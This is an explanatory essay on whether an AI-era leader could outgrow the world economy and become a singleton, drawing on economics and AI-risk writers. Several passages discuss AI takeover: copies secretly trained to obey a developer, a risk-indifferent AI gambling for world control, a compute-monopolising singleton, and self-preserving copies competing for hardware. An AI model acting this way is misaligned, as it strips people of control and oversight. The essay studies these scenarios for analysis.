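Davidson considers why a bloc of countries might choose not to outgrow the rest of the world even if nobody could stop it. Imagine 100 people who each control 1 per cent of the world economy, with bigger economies growing faster. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If the smallest possible majority broke away each time, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group ever broke away.

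But foresight wouldn't necessarily protect the first 49. Two equal people are safe from each other, because neither is a majority. In a group of three, two could exclude the third and then be safe. A group of four is safe, because any three who excluded the fourth would then be in danger from one another. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe too. So 64 of the 100 could outgrow the other 36 and then have no reason to turn on each other. This arrangement is fragile, though, because if one of the 64 dropped out, 32 of the remaining 63 could safely exclude the other 31.

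Davidson gives four replies of his own:

- The bloc might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold it together, and no smaller group within it might have a comparable cause.
- Its members might use AI to make binding promises not to split.
- If the leader is a single country, its government can prevent half of the economy from breaking away.

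He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The reply about government seems right for a stable state, but it assumes that factions wouldn't fight for control of the government, even though control would be worth more than ever. If AI made promises binding, the bloc could also use it to guarantee outsiders a share, which would give them less reason to resist.

### Sunlight and permanent leads

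Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead to take control of the rest. Suppose a country with a quarter of Earth's land and energy produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. Once technology stops improving and others catch up, its share will fall back towards a quarter. But if it has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy by then, it can keep 90 per cent of output even after everyone has the same technology.

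A smaller lead might not grow in this way. If a country with 60 per cent of world output claimed 60 per cent of the energy and others claimed the rest, their shares of output would stay the same. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Other countries would have a strong reason to prevent this, unless the leader convinced them that it would respect their independence.

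It would also take time. Growing enough to use a billion times more energy than reaches Earth would take an economy about 30 doublings, or 60 weeks at the two-week pace. Spacecraft now take months or years to reach other planets, so it would probably take much longer. The law is also unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but leaves unclear who owns what they collect there. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start work on rules for such property before an intelligence explosion.

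### If sharing is cheap, would the leader do it?

Giving everyone on Earth $10,000 a year would cost about $82 trillion, or most of what the world now produces. For a leader that produced 1,000 times as much as today's world, it would cost less than a tenth of one per cent of output. A leader that could use all the Sun's energy could give away an even smaller share, since a millionth of that energy is more than a thousand times what the Earth receives. A leader that cared even slightly about other people could therefore make them all rich while giving up very little.

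But people often don't do things even when they would cost little. In 1970 the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their income in foreign aid, and most have never reached that figure. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The comparison is harsh because the foundation had received its shares only two months earlier and has committed $25 billion to health research and AI safety measures.

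Fast growth also gives a leader a reason to delay sharing. If it put off a fixed gift for two weeks, the gift would take half as large a share of its wealth, and another two weeks would halve that share again. A leader that wanted to stay dominant might also see rich outsiders as a threat, which would concern it more than the money.

A promise of a fixed percentage avoids the problem of delay if the leader makes it early and can't take it back. Anthropic has said it will put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, though it hasn't settled who will benefit, according to ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). If the company ever produced $100 trillion a year for its shareholders, 5 per cent would be about $600 for each person on Earth. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their own shares to philanthropy, but those pledges aren't legally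 binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion, while nobody yet knows who will lead and everyone has something to gain from a guarantee.

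## Would producing most of world output make an actor a singleton?

An actor could produce most of the world's output and still not be a singleton, either because it could not act as one unit or because others could destroy it. Russia produces about 2 per cent of world output, but its nuclear weapons could destroy the cities of a country that produced 90 per cent. An actor might also gain control through weapons or a treaty while producing much less than half of world output.

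### Who would be in charge?

If output doubled every two weeks, a ten-week head start would take the United States from 25 to 91 per cent of world output. But if 50 companies of equal size produced that 91 per cent, each would have less than 2 per cent of world output, and its main competitors would be the other 49. Only the government could use their combined output for a common purpose. It can already tax companies and direct production in wartime, so a country could become a singleton if its government kept control of its companies. Keeping control would be harder if officials relied on the companies' own AI to learn what the companies were doing.

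A bloc of allies has no central authority strong enough to hold its members, and it would need one to become a singleton. Even if the United States and its allies together produced 95 per cent of world output, any member could still refuse to fight, sell technology to outsiders or leave. The American states created a federal government in 1789, but it took a civil war to settle that they couldn't leave.

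A company has a chain of command, but it normally relies on governments to protect its property. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army of more than 200,000 men, yet Parliament took India away from it in 1858, after a rebellion. To be a singleton, a company that produced most of world output would have to be able to resist its own government as well as foreign ones.

Many copies of one AI system could out-produce humanity without forming a single actor, because different people might control them. Grace gives the example of a company that sells its AI to many organisations and adapts each version to the buyer's goals. In a sense, that AI would have taken over the world, but its copies would be working for much of society.

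Grace's example depends on who can change the copies or switch them off. If customers run the copies on their own computers, the developer has little control over them. If the copies run in the developer's data centres, the developer could cut off any customer, or secretly train the copies to obey it. If those copies did nine-tenths of the world's work, the developer might then control the economy without owning it.

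### Could one entity plan a whole economy?

Suppose a planner can wire a power station with ten tonnes of copper, or with five tonnes of aluminium and 200 extra hours of robot time. The engineers know that both will work, but to tell which is less wasteful, they need to know what else the economy could do with the copper, the aluminium and the robots. In a market, they would compare the cost of the two options.

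In the 1920s the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that this problem would defeat any central planner. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Sinclair Davidson, 2024) quotes him as writing that not even the greatest genius could judge the relative importance of countless materials and machines. Private owners divide up this mental work by bidding for what they need. If the state owns everything, nobody buys or sells factories and materials, so these have no genuine prices.

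Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. Hayek (1945) answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board would never have the knowledge to do it well. Much of what matters in an economy is local and temporary, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty. Statistics leave out these details, but market prices let people act on them without anyone having to collect them in one place. If a tin mine fails, for instance, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

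An AI planner with sensors in every machine could collect far more of this knowledge than a ministry could. But Hayek also argued that even a single mind with all the data would need to give each resource something like a price, a number for its value in other uses. Otherwise it would have to rethink the whole plan after every small change.

A single owner can run an internal market without giving up control. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, mentions that a department store may let its departments bid against one another for floor space, though the owner still owns the whole store. An AI system could likewise let its copies bid for copper and overrule the result at any time. Governments have also always ruled over markets they didn't plan. Mises and Hayek's arguments therefore give good reason to doubt that a huge economy could do without internal trade, but much weaker reason to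 doubt that one actor could control it.

Coase asked why companies exist if prices coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. An employer can replace many small contracts with one in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, its managers find it harder to organise each extra activity and more often put resources to the wrong use. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. He expected the costs of organising internally to rise if the firm's activities were far apart or very different, or if prices were likely to change.

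Fast growth would make a planner's job harder. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, half the factories and machines are less than two weeks old, and in the next two weeks the planner has to find uses for as many new ones as now exist. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise only because of change. To make up for the added difficulty, AI managers would have to become faster and better at organising.

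### Does AI make central control easier?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens both main reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can record knowledge that used to exist only in local managers' heads, and it lets headquarters process much more information.

They model a headquarters and $N$ local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. Headquarters can keep track of only $K$ of the cafés. Coordinating a café with the others multiplies the return on its manager's extra effort by $\lambda$. A manager working without headquarters gets a fraction $\alpha$ of the return that the two would get together. Once managers can pass on what they know, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

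$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

In a chain of 100 cafés with $\alpha$ at one half, if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 7.5 times as productive before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, about 1.5 times is enough.

If headquarters can keep track of everything, the threshold falls slightly as the chain grows. The formula would then allow one firm to own the whole world economy, because the model leaves out some of the costs Coase described. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss other limits without modeling them. For example, a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so machines there have to make some of their own decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to work better in turbulent periods, and an economy that doubles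 every two weeks would probably be extremely turbulent.

Company headquarters were taking over local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to plan when each shop would mix dough, which cookies it would bake and when it would hand out free samples, and the store manager's job was to carry out the plan.

AI could also move knowledge the other way. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters often knows more than its local managers about marketing and supply chains. A café owner with good AI might no longer need headquarters. Goldfarb expects this effect to be strong if AI spreads quickly and several developers compete. An actor trying to outgrow the world would keep its best AI to itself, so his argument applies much better to an economy where AI has already spread.

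Sinclair Davidson (not Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay) argues that AI solves neither Mises's problem nor Hayek's. He writes that a company can plan internally only because outside markets supply prices for the things it uses. A company that produces 1 per cent of world output can look up the price of almost anything, but one that produces 99 per cent is nearly the only buyer and seller of most things, so it can learn very little from outside prices. It would have to rely on internal bidding, and Mises would have said that bids between managers who don't own anything aren't real prices.

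Copies of one AI might handle internal bidding better than human managers, who may exaggerate their needs to get a bigger budget. A copy that shared the planner's goals would have no reason to exaggerate, but it could still misjudge what the copper was worth.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes a different objection, that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. A planner couldn't have found out from anyone that people would love it, because nobody knew yet.

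This seems right about consumer products, though Sony was a single company whose co-founder overruled his colleagues. One owner could give many teams of AI researchers their own budgets and let them try things that other teams thought were mistakes. An economy that mostly builds more robots and power stations also has fewer tastes to discover than one that sells music players. Zou argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI substantially strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but that Hayek's argument survives.

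### Have large companies been taking over?

Large companies have produced a growing share of output for at least a century. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2024) collects official records from nine countries, some going back to around 1900. The table gives the paper's approximate figures for the largest companies in several of these countries.

| Countries and measure | Period | Share of the top 1% of companies | Share of the top 0.1% |
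|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (and Austria from 1954), sales | 1920s to 2010s | 40% to 70% | 20% to 50% |
| Denmark and Switzerland, capital | early 1900s to 1980s | 40% to 60% | 10% to 35% |
| British manufacturing, net output | late 1950s to 1980s | 60% to 70% | 30% to 40% |
| Canada, net income | 1940s to 1980s | 40% to 60% | 20% to 40% |
| Australia, net income | 1940s to 2000 | 40% to 80% | 20% to 60% |

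In South Korea, the 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing output rose from about 20 per cent in the early 1970s to 45 per cent in the early 2010s. Ma and colleagues suggest that technology may have eased Hayek's knowledge problem, or that the best firms may now win more of the market. They don't treat the trend as evidence that firms face less competition. When large firms expand into one another's markets, for example, the whole economy can become more concentrated while each market becomes less so.

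These figures show that managers can run much larger organisations than they could in 1900, but they are far from showing that one organisation could run everything. Germany has roughly three million firms, so the top 0.1 per cent is about 3,000 companies, which buy from and compete with one another.

### Would copies of one AI stay on the same side?

People in large organisations often put their own interests first, and this gets harder to notice as the organisation grows. Shulman argued that software minds could avoid this problem. Copies of a mind willing to sacrifice itself for a common aim would be willing too, and groups of such copies would tend to outcompete groups whose members looked after themselves.

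Hanson's post *Shulman On Superorgs* finds two arguments in the paper. The first is that evolution generally favours groups with shared values, because the gains from coordination are huge and the drawbacks of sharing values are small. The second is that for brain emulations the gains are especially large and the drawbacks especially small. The first argument fits history less well, since people have had strong reasons to coordinate for thousands of years and still live in about 200 countries. The second is more convincing because cheap, exact copying is new. It also doesn't depend on emulations. In the seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extends it to intelligent software generally and compares groups of copies to social insects and multicellular organisms.

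Loyal copies would also help a leader keep its head start. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that assesses Bostrom's arguments, explains that parts of an AI system that share its goals would have no reason to leak its secrets. But Wu argues that rivals might make the same discoveries independently, so secrecy alone wouldn't guarantee the leader stayed ahead.

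Identical copies of an AI can still have different goals. If an AI's goal is "make this company grow", all its copies share that goal. If the goal is "keep me running", "me" refers to a different copy in each case, so two copies that need the same computer will compete for it. Owners can also make copies compete by giving them different instructions.

Copies may also diverge through experience. A copy that spends a month running a mine learns different things from one that spends it designing chips, and further training could change their values as well as their skills. The leader could replace every copy with a fresh one each week, but it would lose what the old ones had learned unless it could solve Hayek's problem of collecting dispersed knowledge centrally, this time within a single AI system.

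Multicellular organisms have a similar problem. The cells in a body have almost the same genes, but some mutate and become cancerous, so the body uses its immune system to find and kill them. AI copies could similarly inspect one another. A flaw they all share may be a greater danger, because an attack or argument that turned one copy against the leader might turn every copy, including the inspectors.

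### Power without a growth lead

By Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth. China's larger output didn't help it much against Britain's better ships and guns in the Opium War of 1839–42, which Britain won, taking Hong Kong.

Governments now spend about 2.5 per cent of world output on their armed forces, so an actor that produced only 5 per cent of world output could match their combined spending by putting half its output into weapons. A company that started at 0.01 per cent and doubled its output every two weeks would reach 5 per cent in 18 weeks, compared with 27 weeks to reach half.

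Other countries could respond by spending more. Britain and Germany each devoted at least about half of their output to the Second World War, and if the whole world did the same, the company would again need half of world output. It would also face weapons that governments had already built. A smaller share is therefore most likely to be enough if the company has a much better weapon or takes everyone by surprise.

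The United States had such a weapon in 1945, when it probably produced between a third and a half of world output. In Grace's reading group, one participant suggested that a country with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed probably wouldn't take the gamble, but that an AI indifferent to risk might. Bostrom gives this sort of reason for thinking a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton. But Wu points out that rivals only need enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to build than enough power to dominate. The Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States and still ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949.

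An actor might also gain control by being the only supplier of something everyone else needs. Another participant in the reading group imagined a singleton that supplied all the world's computing power and limited how much anyone could use. It could let people and other AIs live as they liked, as long as none became powerful enough to threaten it. Such a singleton wouldn't need to produce most of the world's output, but it would have to stop anyone else from building computers.

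A singleton could form by treaty, without any actor having a lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, partly because other countries could have outvoted it. Controlling only nuclear weapons wouldn't necessarily have made that body a singleton, but a body that could also disarm any member and control advanced AI might be one.

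Such a treaty might be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. One member of the group noted that a country cheating on a nuclear agreement has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, whereas a country leaving a shared AI project might need only to steal some thumb drives. It would still need a great many chips to run what it stole, and inspectors could count those, but fast growth would leave them little time to do so.

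### How likely do the main writers think it is?

Bostrom, Hanson, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about different premises, and some of them don't need the whole argument to reach their conclusions.

| Writer | Accepts | Doubts or rejects | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Another jump in growth is plausible, and one project could get decisively ahead | His case doesn't depend on output shares or autarky | A singleton is more likely than not, eventually |
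| Hanson | The economy may start doubling within weeks | A small group could get far ahead, or do well without trade | Moderate inequality between places, and no takeover by a small group |
| Christiano | Very fast changes could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised people | One group would make a large enough jump, or keep its technology to itself | Unlikely without an abrupt jump |
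| Kokotajlo | A leader could stay ahead because copying would lag behind invention | A takeover has to wait until the leader produces most of world output | One project could take over even if AI progress is gradual |
| Davidson | A leading country could outgrow the world and phase out trade | Physical capital would double every two weeks soon after AGI | A country probably could, if it stopped its technology from spreading; a company is less likely to |

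Bostrom comes closest to giving a probability, but his estimate covers singletons formed by any route at any date, including a democratic world government centuries from now. Davidson asks whether a leader could outgrow the world. Even if it could, it might be unlikely to try. Hanson mainly argues against a sudden takeover by a small group, and he could be right about that even if Bostrom is right about the long run.

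Hanson and Kokotajlo disagree more directly, about whether copying will keep pace with invention. Christiano wrote in Grace's group that without rapid changes in capability, he saw little reason to expect AI to spread differently from the way technologies usually do.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take a view closer to Bostrom's. They expect competition to push people into handing more decisions to AI, because firms that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't. They also expect those decisions to become centralised, since software is free to copy. Even if developers build several very advanced AIs at about the same time, small differences in intelligence could compound until one AI dominates the others.

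Free copying doesn't by itself favour any one AI, because every developer can copy its own. An AI can run only as many copies as its hardware allows, so it would need much more hardware than its rivals, or much better use of it, to dominate. Growiec and Prettner expect self-improvement to produce such a gap, but they say only that one AI "may dominate" and don't estimate how likely that is.
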